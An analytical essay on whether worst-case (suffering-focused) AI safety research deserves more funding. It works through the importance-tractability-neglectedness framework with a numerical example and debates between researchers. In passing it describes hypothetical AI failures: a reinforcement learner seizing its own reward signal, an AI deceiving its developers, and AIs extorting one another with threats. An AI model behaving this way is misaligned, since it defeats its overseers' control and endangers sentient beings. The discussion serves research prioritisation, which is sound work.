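# Neglectedness and diminishing returns as an argument for funding worst-case AI safety work

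## Worst-case AI safety work and the three-factor framework

Worst-case AI safety work is research aimed at reducing the suffering that advanced artificial intelligence could cause, including suffering that might follow if people lost control of an AI system. The field is far smaller than AI alignment, whose researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. A few organizations with a special concern for suffering argue that worst-case work deserves more money, largely because it gets so little now. They reason that cheap, useful projects probably remain undone where few people have looked.

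The argument from neglectedness and diminishing returns is about what an extra dollar buys. A donor who thinks AI may become powerful enough for its failures to be catastrophic can fund work that makes such a failure less likely or work that makes it less harmful. In the simplest model, expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. Cutting either by a tenth reduces expected harm by the same amount, so the donor only has to ask which one an extra dollar would reduce by a larger percentage.

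### Making failure less likely, or less bad

Mainstream alignment work aims to make failure less likely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the goal of such research as developing technical measures that keep AI systems from causing harm. One technique it mentions is representation engineering, in which researchers look inside a neural network for the patterns of activity that accompany a concept such as honesty. They can then monitor those patterns for warning signs or alter them to change the model's behavior. If this worked on a powerful system, that system would be less likely to deceive its developers. The same paper holds that every safety technique has conditions under which it stands a real chance of failing, and a donor who agrees will want to know what happens when a technique fails.

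Worst-case researchers most fear the outcomes of suffering risks, or s-risks. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as a risk whose bad outcome would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond everything that has happened on Earth. Human extinction alone does not qualify, since it leaves nobody to suffer. Sotala and Gloor, then at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, note that a civilization might one day spread across millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of its inhabitants lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would exceed that of all the atrocities in history.

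The minds need not be human, and nobody need intend the suffering. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, imagines an AI that simulates the course of evolution many times over because the results are useful for some unrelated goal. If the simulations were detailed enough, the creatures in them might be able to feel. Nothing in such an AI's goals calls for suffering, but nothing in them rules it out either. (This is speculative, and Gloor presents it as one possibility on a list.)

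Worst-case AI safety work looks for ways to prevent outcomes like these. One example is Gloor's proposal for a backup goal function, in which developers would give an AI its goals in layers. The top layer would hold the ambitious goal, perhaps some full account of human values. If that layer's implementation did not meet certain safety criteria, a simpler and more modest goal would take over, with less room for a disastrous error. The AI would still have failed to do what its developers wanted, but the failure would cause less suffering. Gloor offered this as a preliminary idea and named two difficulties. People with different values would have to agree on the safety criteria, and the backup would have to take over exactly when it should.

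A backup goal is a fail-safe measure, meaning it improves the outcome if control fails. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* explains that worst-case work covers more than fail-safes, because an AI that does exactly what its owners want could still be involved in a disaster. For example, a hostile AI might threaten to create suffering in order to extort something from a well-behaved one. Researchers have proposed giving the well-behaved AI a surrogate goal, so that it also cares about something harmless and arbitrary, and an extortionist would threaten that instead of sentient beings. Surrogate goals are worst-case work but not fail-safes, because they are meant for an AI that is still under control.

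### Average and marginal returns

A donor choosing between the two fields needs to know the marginal return of each, meaning what the next dollar would achieve. Past records can mislead because they show the average return. Suppose that a vaccination charity has spent $10 million and saved 2,000 lives, or one life per $5,000. The staff went to the easiest villages first, however, and saving the next life will cost $20,000, so the marginal return is a quarter of the average. The marginal return can also be higher than the average. A research field with nothing to show for its first million dollars may be one cheap experiment away from a useful result.

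Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where she was managing director, applied this reasoning to global health. She gives the example of a funder choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. Malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, while cancers and other tumours killed about 7,420 people of that age in all high-income countries together. A season of preventive malaria drugs costs between $5 and $6.50 per child. The funder therefore starts with the best malaria opportunities and moves on to weaker ones until the next dollar would save as many children through cancer treatment. From then on, it funds both causes. The aim is to equalize marginal returns, so the funder may not spend its whole budget on the cause that was best at first.

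A funder working on malaria can count deaths and look up the price of a drug, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a research grant has prevented. Funders who lack such data often ask three cruder questions: how important, how tractable and how neglected is the problem? Oehlsen describes these as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness when a direct estimate is too hard or too prone to error. On that view, neglectedness matters only as evidence of how much good an additional dollar would do.

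### The three factors

Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours adopted it, according to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the discussion site EA Forum.

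The quantitative version gives each factor an exact meaning:

- Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the share of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar brings.

Multiplied together, they give

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar.

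The "% of problem solved" in the denominator of the first fraction cancels with the numerator of the second, and the "% increase in resources" in the denominator of the second cancels with the numerator of the third. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal return the donor wanted to find.

Tractability is defined as the share of a problem solved per percentage increase in resources to keep it separate from neglectedness. A per-dollar measure would already reflect how crowded the field was, so multiplying it by neglectedness would count the crowding twice. Let *R* be the resources a field already has, *p(R)* the share of the problem solved with them, and *I* the value of solving all of it. The next dollar is worth *I* × *p′(R)*, where *p′* is the slope of *p*. This equals *I* × [*R* × *p′(R)*] × 1/*R*, where the bracketed term is tractability and 1/*R* is neglectedness.

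80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures tractability (under the name "solvability") as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the direct effort would solve. Tractability is usually the hardest of the three factors to estimate because it requires a forecast, whereas a field's budget is a fact about the present.

Importance and neglectedness can favour different causes. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* notes that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. Importance, if measured only by deaths, favours cancer by 8 to 1, while neglectedness favours tuberculosis by 100 to 1. If doubling research money would solve the same fraction of either disease, the next dollar does 100 ÷ 8, or about 12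 times, as much good against tuberculosis. This result depends entirely on that assumption about doubling.

Cotton-Barratt derived the same product from a model of research on a problem of unknown difficulty. He assumed that an extra dollar now raises the chance of a solution this year by *k*/*z*, where *k* is a constant and *z* is the money spent on the problem so far. If having the solution a year sooner is worth *B*, the dollar is worth *kB*/*z*, and the three factors are *B*, *k* and 1/*z*. For a field that other funders will keep supporting, his simplified formula uses annual spending instead of the total. He applied it to nuclear fusion, assuming spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times its present level. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ (5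 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit for each dollar.

Cotton-Barratt took the match between his model and the informal framework as some evidence that the framework is robust. This evidence is fairly weak, because the division by *z* results from his assumption about difficulty, and someone who doubts that small fields offer better returns will doubt that assumption too.

### A running example

Suppose mainstream alignment work gets $200 million a year and worst-case work gets $2 million. Suppose also that the two problems are equally important and that each doubling of resources solves 1% of either one.

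| | Mainstream alignment work | Worst-case AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | $200 million | $2 million |
| Importance (relative) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the problem solved per doubling | 1% | 1% |
| Increase in resources from one extra dollar | 0.0000005% | 0.00005% |
| Good done by the next dollar (relative) | 1 | 100 |

The next dollar does 100 times as much good in the smaller field. Importance and tractability are the same on both sides, so they drop out of the comparison, and the ratio of the returns is just the ratio of the budgets turned upside down. (The 1% doesn't matter. Any other figure gives the same answer, provided that it is the same for both fields.)

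The ratio of 100 applies to the next dollar, and a large grant would do somewhat worse. An extra $1 million would take worst-case work from $2 million to $3 million, which is 0.585 of a doubling. It would take mainstream work from $200 million to $201 million, which is about 0.0072 of a doubling. The ratio for the whole grant is about 81. If worst-case work grew to $20 million a year while mainstream work stayed at $200 million, the ratio for the next dollar would drop to 10, and at equal budgets it would be 1. Even if every assumption in the example held, the result would support moving money towards the smaller field for a while, but not abandoning the larger one.

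Comparing annual budgets also assumes that the two fields have grown at the same rate. Neglectedness properly depends on everything people have already put in, but the example counts only this year's spending. In Cotton-Barratt's model, when a field grows at a steady and fairly slow rate, its total spending to date is roughly this year's budget divided by the growth rate. If two fields have grown at the same rate, their totals are therefore in the same ratio as their budgets, and the donor's ratio remains 100. If mainstream work had grown twice as fast, more of its spending would be recent, so its total would be only about 50 times that of worst-case work, and the donor's ratio would fall to 50.

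These figures are illustrative. Real spending is harder to count, and every assumption behind the 100 needs testing. Whether the two problems are equally important depends partly on values. Someone with a suffering-focused view, which gives special priority to preventing suffering, would weigh them differently from someone who cares most about securing a flourishing future. The assumption that doubling the work on either problem would bring equal progress is a guess about research that mostly hasn't been done yet. Because the factors multiply, an error in any of them changes the result in proportion. If a doubling of worst-case work solved only a fifth as much of its problem as a doubling of mainstream work did, the 100 would become 20.

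The estimate also depends on where the donor draws the boundary between the fields. 80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness have to describe the same problem, and *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a post on back-of-the-envelope estimates of this sort, gives an example where it is easy to get this wrong. Someone assessing "better decision-making in institutions" might count the benefit of making every important institution wiser, but count as spending only the salaries of people who use that label for their work. The field then looks far more neglected than it is. The donor could make the same mistake with AI by counting all the suffering that AI might cause but only the budgets of a few self-described worst-case researchers. If some of the $200 million also makes failures less severe, the $2 million understates what people already spend on the problem.

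## The case made by suffering-focused organizations

Gloor made an early version of the argument in his 2016 report proposing backup goals. He wrote it for the Foundational Research Institute, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, and credits the central idea to the researcher Brian Tomasik.

Gloor argues that many things must go right before AI can bring about a future mostly free of suffering. The right people would have to build the first AI that outstrips all others. They would need a satisfactory account of what values it should have and a way to give it those values. They might also have to settle open questions in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. Gloor gives no probabilities for these steps, but if there were four independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, all four would succeed about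 24% of the time. The other 76% would include some futures far worse than others. Gloor wants some researchers to work on avoiding the worst of these while others try for the best outcome.

### How the worst outcomes could arise

Gloor describes three types of bad outcome. In the first, "controlled AI gone bad", the developers succeed in giving an AI the goals they want, but the goals are bad. An AI whose goals concerned only humans might ignore the suffering of animals or digital minds. Religious fundamentalists might build an AI to punish sinners. Or the developers might give every living person a planet or a galaxy to rule, with no limits on what they do there, and some of the rulers would be sadists.

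The second type is the near miss, in which an AI's goals come close to human values but contain an error that produces great suffering. For example, if developers described humanlike beings correctly but made a mistake about the conditions in which they thrive, the AI might fill as much of the universe as it could with miserable creatures. An AI with no interest in humanlike beings would have no reason to do this, so a near miss could be worse than a complete failure of control.

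The third type is uncontrolled AI, which pursues goals that nobody intended. Such an AI might run the simulations of evolution that Gloor worried about, build a workforce of digital minds that can feel pain, or fight other AIs it met in space. In each case, the suffering would be a by-product of something else the AI was doing.

This led Gloor to a rather surprising idea about which goals are most dangerous. Suppose that one AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible, while another only wants to protect a single paperclip. The first has a reason to be frugal with workers and simulations, because it could have turned the same resources into paperclips. The second gives up almost nothing by spending whole galaxies on guarding against remote threats, so it may create far more minds along the way. (Gloor adds that an AI with easily satisfied goals might also be easier to bargain with, which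 would count in its favour.)

### What researchers could do about them

Gloor suggests guarding against bad goals in a controlled AI by spreading concern for all sentient beings, encouraging people with different values to cooperate, and funding whichever AI project has the best values. He notes that his institute and others had already thought a great deal about this. His other proposals had received less attention.

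One of them is differential progress, which means choosing the order in which to solve problems. Researchers would first solve the problems behind the worst near misses, so that later advances in AI safety would be unlikely to end in one. For instance, they might compare several ways of specifying an AI's values by asking how bad the result would be if each failed at its weakest point. They would then develop the method with the least terrible failures, even if another had a better chance of working perfectly.

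A second proposal is to concentrate on the AI designs whose failures would be worst. Gloor's main example is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to increase a reward signal. A sufficiently capable system might seize control of the signal and give itself the maximum reward forever. Like the AI with one paperclip to protect, it would then have little else to spend its resources on. Gloor therefore thought that safety work on reinforcement learners might be especially valuable, including research on ways to interrupt them safely. He also argued that fail-safe researchers can choose more freely what to study. They need less control over an AI's values because they are trying only to rule out the worst outcomes. They can therefore work on whichever design seems likely to arrive first, even if mainstream researchers may see it as a dead end because its values are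 hard to control.

The remaining proposals, which include backup goals and dummy goals, aim to make a failure less harmful. Dummy goals are meant for experiments in the early stages of AI research. A dummy goal would be easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to measure their progress with it. It would also lead to a tolerable outcome if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent during a test. Gloor expected researchers who already worried about safety to welcome such precautions, but a project unconcerned about safety to be much harder to persuade.

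Sotala and Gloor later added a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If an AI had a full representation of human values, *V*, and tried to maximize it, a small error such as a flipped sign could make it maximize −*V* instead and seek out whatever people most want to avoid. Yudkowsky suggested never giving the AI a complete representation of human values. The same error would then do less damage, because the AI would lack the information needed to identify a state worse than death. Sotala and Gloor also pointed out that if an AI's backup goal were to reduce suffering, a rival AI could create suffering to coerce it.

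Most of this is a list of research questions. Gloor doesn't estimate what any of his proposals would cost or how much risk it would remove, so a donor in 2016 could have learned from him that there was work to fund, but not how cost-effective it would be.

### Neglect and ease

Gloor concludes that fail-safe measures are neglected and often "less ambitious" than mainstream work, and so "might end up being more tractable". Neglectedness and tractability are separate claims, since a neglected field can also be intractable.

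In the running example, neglect alone accounts for the donor's ratio of 100. If worst-case work were also easier, so that doubling its resources solved 2% of its problem instead of 1%, the ratio would rise to 200.

Gloor is more confident that this work is neglected than that it is easy. In his abstract he says that avoiding very bad outcomes "might be much easier" than getting everything right. His conclusion is equally tentative, though in one sentence of his introduction he makes the claim without hedging. A year later, Sotala and Gloor made the stronger claim that it "seems much easier" to give an AI goals that merely keep it from causing vast suffering than to give it the full range of human values, which may require getting a great many details right.

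In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Gloor compared creating vast happiness without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye in the space of all possible futures. They wrote that steering away from a class of terrible futures could arguably be easier. This is a reasonable point about the range of futures that would satisfy each goal, but tractability depends on how much additional effort would improve the odds. More work would achieve little if terrible futures were already very unlikely, or if nobody knew how to make them less likely.

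80,000 Hours is less optimistic about what people can do now. In *S-risks*, a profile of the field for people choosing a career, it says that work on s-risks could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than on its top-priority problems. Current work is mostly research and encouraging others to join the field, and the organization advises people to understand the area well before trying to achieve anything substantial. Its article *Particularly neglected causes you could work on* lists s-risks among problems where a person might make an outsized difference, but warns that fields of this sort "might be full of dead ends".

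A shortage of known opportunities weakens the case for an immediate large grant more than the case for research. Gloor had already argued that studying whether fail-safe measures are feasible has high information value, because it could show which ones deserve more work. On that reasoning, a donor might fund a small amount of exploration even if most of the ideas proved useless.

### How much is at stake

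Progress on a minor problem isn't worth much even if it takes little money, so the argument also depends on the worst outcomes mattering about as much as the failures that mainstream researchers try to prevent. Sotala and Gloor defend this claim most fully. They hold that a risk deserves work if its outcome is severe enough, its probability is reasonable, and people can reduce either one. They think s-risks meet all three conditions and are comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

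Sotala and Gloor cite a study in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients who responded considered some conditions worse than death, including incontinence and dependence on a feeding tube. They reason that a civilization could likewise survive in a state worse than extinction. They distinguish between futures in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones and futures in which only a fraction of a vast population suffers. Both count as s-risks, though people will disagree about how bad the second kind is. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, might accept it if it came with a much larger number of happy lives. Prioritarians, who think helping the worst off matters most, would be more reluctant.

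Their argument about probability rests partly on history. Better ships enabled the transatlantic slave trade, and industrial methods enabled factory farming. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Sotala and Gloor also report the reply that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", and so will give up factory farming once there is a cheaper way to make meat. They accept that efficiency can reduce suffering in this way, but point out that it could also lead to suffering, for instance in game worlds filled with simulated characters that can feel.

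Althaus and Gloor add that any single scenario involving astronomical suffering may be improbable, while the chance of at least one happening is fairly high. If there were ten independent routes to such an outcome, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. The argument works only if the individual probabilities are not tiny. If each route had a 0.01% chance, the total would be about 0.1%.

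In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020), Tobias Baumann, a researcher on s-risks, considers whether a donor who wants to reduce future suffering should concentrate on the very worst futures. He compares a future without severe suffering, a future with about as much as there is now, and a future with astronomical amounts. To use illustrative numbers that are not Baumann's, suppose the second contains 1 unit of suffering and has a 50% chance of happening, while the third contains 1,000 units and has a 1% chance. The second contributes 0.5 units to expected suffering and the third contributes 10, so preventing the third matters more despite its lower probability. Baumann worries about pushing this kind of reasoning too far, because a large enough harm could then take priority however improbable it was. He supports a moderate rather than exclusive focus on the worst cases.

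80,000 Hours disagrees more directly with the claim that the probabilities are comparable. It considers suffering on a vast scale very likely if the future holds enormous numbers of individuals. But it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, and says this is partly why it focuses more on extinction. It also says this is hard to know because so few people have studied the question.

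Some of this disagreement comes from the definition of an s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay describes a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. That is an s-risk by Althaus and Gloor's definition, but few people outside the suffering-focused camp would call it worse than extinction. If a donor cared only about outcomes worse than extinction, and on that basis considered worst-case work a tenth as important as mainstream work, the ratio of 100 in the running example would drop to 10.

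### Why so few people work on it

Gloor saw wide agreement as one of the strengths of fail-safe measures, which he thought people with virtually any other value system would find positive or at worst unobjectionable. But if nearly everyone would welcome the work, one might expect someone to have funded it already.

One reason for the neglect is that people can welcome work without giving it priority. A classical utilitarian may be glad that someone is studying backup goals but still think that money does more good helping to secure a flourishing future. Gloor also says that researchers at his own institute hadn't looked closely at fail-safe measures earlier because they were too busy with the broader question of whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for people who want to reduce suffering. In that case at least, the neglect didn't result from anyone examining the idea and rejecting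 it.

Althaus and Gloor offer a more general explanation in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay. People overestimate the chance of good events and tend to believe what they want to be true. Thinking about immense suffering every day is demoralizing, whereas working towards a utopia is inspiring. Preventing extinction also appeals to self-interest because it protects one's own life and family, while the victims of an s-risk may be distant, strange and hard to empathize with. Because people seldom discuss these outcomes, many never learn how they could arise.

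Althaus and Gloor infer from this neglect that there should be "several low-hanging fruits", and that research on preventing s-risks may have particularly high marginal value. The psychological explanation matters because it attributes low funding to something other than the quality of the work. It is plausible, but they cite only studies of human judgment in general and no evidence on how AI safety funders or researchers choose their projects, so it is hard to say how much of the gap these biases explain.

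Baumann is more cautious about the psychology. He agrees that wishful thinking might lead people to dismiss s-risks, but notes that pessimism bias also exists and that the overall direction of bias is unclear. People may also overestimate how much they can influence the distant future, which would make work on s-risks look more valuable than it is.

Baumann also raises a difficulty in measuring neglect. Few people work on s-risks now, but others may do so later, and if they would solve the problem anyway, work done today adds less than the problem's present neglect suggests. Whether they would depends on whether people in the future will care. Nearly everyone would have a reason to prevent an outcome that was bad for all of them, but far fewer might object if the only victims were animals or artificial minds. Baumann thinks advocates may need to make sure the relevant people care.

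Baumann developed the practical side in later work. The abstract of *How can we reduce s-risks?* (Baumann, 2021) calls avoiding s-risks a plausible priority for many value systems. Baumann chose interventions that seemed promising in terms of importance, tractability and neglectedness. He left out those that were too hard to influence or likely to provoke a backlash, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether. His short book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) concentrates on s-risks he considers both realistic and avoidable. In *Review of the book* (2023), the philosopher Mat Rozas summarizes its argument that preventing these risks is a sound priority because they are not negligible and what people do now could make them more or less likely. This argument rests mainly on importance and tractability, and a reader could accept it without any view about how funding affects returns.

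### From AI safety to AI governance

By 2026 some suffering-focused writers were also applying the three-factor framework to AI policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes a field of research on how laws, institutions and norms for AI could reduce suffering. The field would cover areas ranging from public health and animal welfare to warfare and the welfare of AI systems. Researchers would choose among these areas by comparing their importance, tractability and neglectedness.

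Many of the measures the Center has in mind are already part of mainstream governance, including evaluating AI systems, restricting some of their uses and promoting international cooperation. Researchers would ask whether existing proposals also reduce suffering and how to change them if they don't. Some of this work would be cheap to fund, since amending a policy that other people have drafted is easier than writing a new one. But the overlap also makes it harder to say which projects belong to the field.

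The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* considers the case against working on AI. AI now gets so much attention that it may no longer be neglected as a whole. Economic and strategic pressures drive its development, and a small group of altruists may be unable to change its course. The Center recommends taking AI seriously without excluding other work. It still describes worst-case AI safety as a "highly neglected" subarea, along with research on artificial suffering and cooperation between AI systems. So a donor could consider AI crowded as a whole and still think that worst-case safety could use more money.

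In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue that the neglect lies in society's values. They divide AI-driven suffering risks into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that follows flawed human values. They are most concerned about the last. For example, an AI that had absorbed present-day attitudes to animals might expand factory farming and make it much harder for later generations to abandon the practice. Technical success at alignment wouldn't prevent this and might even preserve those flawed values.

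Leighton and Veldran ask policymakers and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control and cooperate internationally. Leighton, who directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, applies the same concern to government more broadly in *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, with examples ranging from dying patients denied morphine to autonomous weapons that nobody can switch off. The blind spot he and Veldran describe is a lack of attention. It may well come with a lack of money, but not necessarily, and only spending goes into the denominator of the neglectedness formula.

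### The argument in five premises

The reasoning in these texts fits together as follows:

1. **The stakes are comparable.** Reducing the suffering that AI could cause by some percentage is worth about as much as reducing the chance of AI failure by the same percentage.
2. **The work can succeed.** Worst-case AI safety work can reduce that suffering by a meaningful amount.
3. **Funding is much lower.** Worst-case work receives far less money than mainstream alignment work.
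4. **Returns diminish.** As either field grows, each extra dollar achieves less, and the decline follows a similar curve in both.
5. **The low funding has causes unrelated to quality.** Funders have not stayed away because they found the opportunities to be poor.

If all five premises are true, the next dollar probably does more good in worst-case work. The fifth is included because low funding can be evidence of low returns, as it would be if well-informed funders had examined the field and found nothing worth supporting.

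The texts differ in which premises they defend. In the table, "asserted" means that the text states the premise with little support, and "assumed" means that it relies on the premise without stating it.

| Premise | Gloor | Sotala and Gloor | Center on Long-Term Risk | Baumann (2020) | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparable stakes | Defended for suffering-focused views | Defended | Defended | Defended in a moderate form | Doubted for outcomes worse than extinction |
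| 2. The work can succeed | Defended tentatively | Defended | Defended briefly | Left open | Asserted, with fewer known opportunities |
| 3. Much lower funding | Asserted | Asserted about research, not money | Asserted about effort, not money | Asserted, with a caveat about future work | Supported by a headcount, not a budget |
| 4. Diminishing returns | Assumed | Not used | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
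| 5. Causes unrelated to quality | One example | Not used | Defended from psychology | Discussed, with no firm conclusion | Not addressed |

The fourth premise gets the least support, although the inference from neglect to easy opportunities depends on it. Gloor lists neglect as an advantage without explaining why it should raise returns, and Althaus and Gloor infer easy opportunities directly from neglect. Sotala and Gloor mention that little research exists but draw no conclusion about marginal returns, so their case doesn't depend on the fourth premise.

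Baumann concludes that further work on s-risks seems valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". The ratio of 100 in the running example is two orders of magnitude, so a donor who shared his view would have to think some other factor offsets most of the funding gap. Fairly ordinary doubts could offset that much. If worst-case work were a tenth as important as mainstream work, and each doubling of its resources solved a fifth as much of the problem, the ratio would be 100 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2.

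## The view that mainstream alignment work already reduces the worst outcomes

Two of Gloor's three types of bad outcome, near misses and uncontrolled AI, are alignment failures that mainstream researchers work to prevent. If they succeeded, no AI would build a suffering workforce against its developers' wishes, whatever the researchers thought about s-risks. Counting only self-described s-risk researchers therefore leaves out most of the people whose work prevents vast suffering.

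Keeping control would help with later problems too. People who could still correct their AI systems might notice that one was causing suffering and stop it. They could also ask well-behaved AIs to solve problems that nobody can solve today, such as how to respond to threats from a hostile AI.

Some s-risk researchers accept part of this view. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, grants that a problem is less neglected than it looks if the best ways of tackling it also serve other goals. He gives the example of reducing political polarization, which may make s-risks less likely and which many people already work on because they want more effective government.

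### What researchers would do if they cared only about s-risks

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, took the view much further in an EA Forum discussion, *Is AI safety still neglected?* After another participant called suffering-focused work the neglected part of AI safety, Byrnes replied that if safety researchers cared exclusively about s-risks, their output would "look substantially the same as it does today". He thought few of them spent their time trying to give an AI the full range of human values, which is the kind of alignment that worries s-risk researchers most. Those who thought about it were often asking whether anyone should attempt it.

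Byrnes had already defended mainstream work at greater length on the same site. MichaelStJules (2021) had asked there, in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, how people weighed the possible benefits of safety research against the chance that it would make some s-risks more likely. Byrnes gave the example of a researcher who works out what would happen if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in an AI's computer or a programmer got a sign wrong. He thought it clearly better for someone to have considered this than for nobody to have.

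MichaelStJules doubted that researchers could tell whether they were making AI safer, since they get so little feedback. Byrnes replied by imagining two equally skilled teams about to play a complicated board game for the first time. One team studies the rules for an hour, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. The first team gets no feedback either, and some of its ideas may be bad, but Byrnes would still bet on it.

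Byrnes then sorted technical safety publications into those that are helpful on certain plausible views and harmless on all the others, and those that are helpful on some views but harmful on others. He put most current technical work in the first group and suspected that MichaelStJules would put almost all of it in the second. MichaelStJules pointed out that research on teaching an AI human values could contribute to a risky attempt later, even if the original researchers had come to think the attempt unwise.

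Neither of them checked a sample of publications to see which group was larger. Byrnes also declared a conflict of interest, and another commenter who had spent a lot of time on AI safety warned that people like himself were probably biased towards believing that it does good.

In the later discussion, a participant objected that researchers who cared only about s-risks would have priorities closer to those of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which concentrates on conflict between AIs. Byrnes replied that he had been thinking of technical work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most things people can. He put most research on conflict in a separate category, and said that a world more worried about s-risks would do more work in every category. This makes his claim much narrower, because it leaves out much of the work that suffering-focused organizations want to fund.

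Another participant pointed out a weakness in this objection too. Groups with different values may also hold different beliefs about how AI will develop, so the Center's research agenda doesn't show what other researchers would do if only their values changed.

### Whether risk falls steadily

The view also depends on each improvement in alignment making vast suffering less likely. MichaelStJules doubted this. An AI with no interest in conscious beings might kill everyone, leaving nobody to suffer. Bringing its goals somewhat closer to human ones could give it an interest in creating sentient beings or keeping them alive, without ensuring that it treated them well.

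Byrnes replied by comparing AI development to darts. The bullseye, worth many points, is an AI that tries to do what people want. Parts of the board around it have large negative scores, because an AI with goals vaguely like those its developers intended could create immense suffering. Missing the board scores zero, since an AI devoted to paperclips would presumably have no use for other minds. If developers were going to miss the board anyway, better aim could make things worse by landing the dart in one of the negative areas.

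But Byrnes thought hitting the board would be easy. Everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they intend, and they would try the obvious techniques even if no safety researchers existed. He thought those techniques would be enough to hit the board but not the bullseye, so better aim from there would improve the outcome. He warned that this reasoning applied to the kind of AI he studied and considered most likely, and that in other designs, reasonable efforts might still produce an AI with an essentially random goal, such as making everything in its field of view white.

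MichaelStJules wasn't convinced. He saw a continuum between random goals and the intended ones, and asked why moving an AI's goals along it would increase s-risks near the random end but stop doing so further along. Even if the goals were sure to land somewhere near the intended ones, he doubted that bringing them closer would reduce s-risks on net. In the later discussion, a participant who didn't think that most alignment work clearly increases s-risks still put the odds that it does close to even.

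This disagreement affects how much mainstream alignment work should count as worst-case work. If mainstream work prevents some terrible outcomes but makes others more likely, a donor should count only the net effect, which could be small even though the field is large.

### The earlier debate about academic research

EA Forum contributors had already debated how much ordinary academic research should count towards AI safety as a whole. One of them estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, compared with at most a few hundred people in dedicated safety research. Some academic work helps with safety even when that isn't its purpose. For example, plenty of people are trying to fix systems that fail whenever their input is noisy, because such systems are commercially useless as well as unsafe.

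The contributor estimated the academic contribution by multiplying several fractions: the share of academic AI work that bears on the safety of present systems, the share of that work that will carry over to future systems, and its usefulness relative to dedicated research. He assumed that relevant academic work was 80% less effective than dedicated research, and still concluded that the academic contribution was at least of the same order. For illustration, if there are 90,000 academics and 2% of their work is relevant, they are worth 360 dedicated researchers after the 80% discount, or 36 if only 0.2% is relevant. The contributor was confident that the academic share was notable but had little confidence in his estimate of its size.

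Critics replied that the hardest alignment problems need focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would probably contribute little to solving them. One critic guessed that the dedicated groups had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Another pointed out that nearly every cause gets accidental help from neighbouring fields, so this help changes the ranking only where one cause gets proportionately more of it than others, which is most likely for causes that look very small.

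Worst-case AI safety work looks very small. In the running example, it gets $2 million a year, while mainstream alignment work gets $200 million. If just 1% of the mainstream work were as useful as worst-case work for reducing the severity of the worst outcomes, the effective size of the worst-case field would double.

### Adding overlap to the running example

Let the overlap share, *f*, be the fraction of each dollar spent on mainstream work that reduces severity as effectively as worst-case work would. It excludes suffering avoided only because fewer AIs fail, since the running example already credits mainstream work with that. It includes, for example, the value of being able to interrupt an AI safely, which might limit the damage after a failure.

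Worst-case work has $2 million in dedicated funding. If a share *f* of the $200 million for mainstream alignment work also reduces severity, the effective resources for reducing severity are 2 + 200*f* million dollars. With a 10% overlap, that is $22 million.

In the running example, an extra dollar's return is proportional to one divided by the resources already in place. A worst-case dollar therefore earns 1/(2 + 200*f*). A mainstream dollar earns 1/200 for making failure less likely, and it also earns a share *f* of what a worst-case dollar would, which is *f*/(2 + 200*f*). The donor's ratio is the first return divided by the sum of the other two:

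[1/(2 + 200*f*)] ÷ [1/200 + *f*/(2 + 200*f*)] = 200/(2 + 400*f*).

Half of the 400*f* (200*f*) arises because past mainstream work has already solved part of the severity problem, and the other half because the next dollar spent on mainstream work would also help solve it.

| Overlap share | Effective resources for reducing severity | Donor's ratio | Ratio if only severity counts |
|---|---|---|---|
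| 0% | $2 million | 100 | No limit |
| 1% | $4 million | 33 | 100 |
| 10% | $22 million | 4.8 | 10 |
| 50% | $102 million | 1.0 | 2 |

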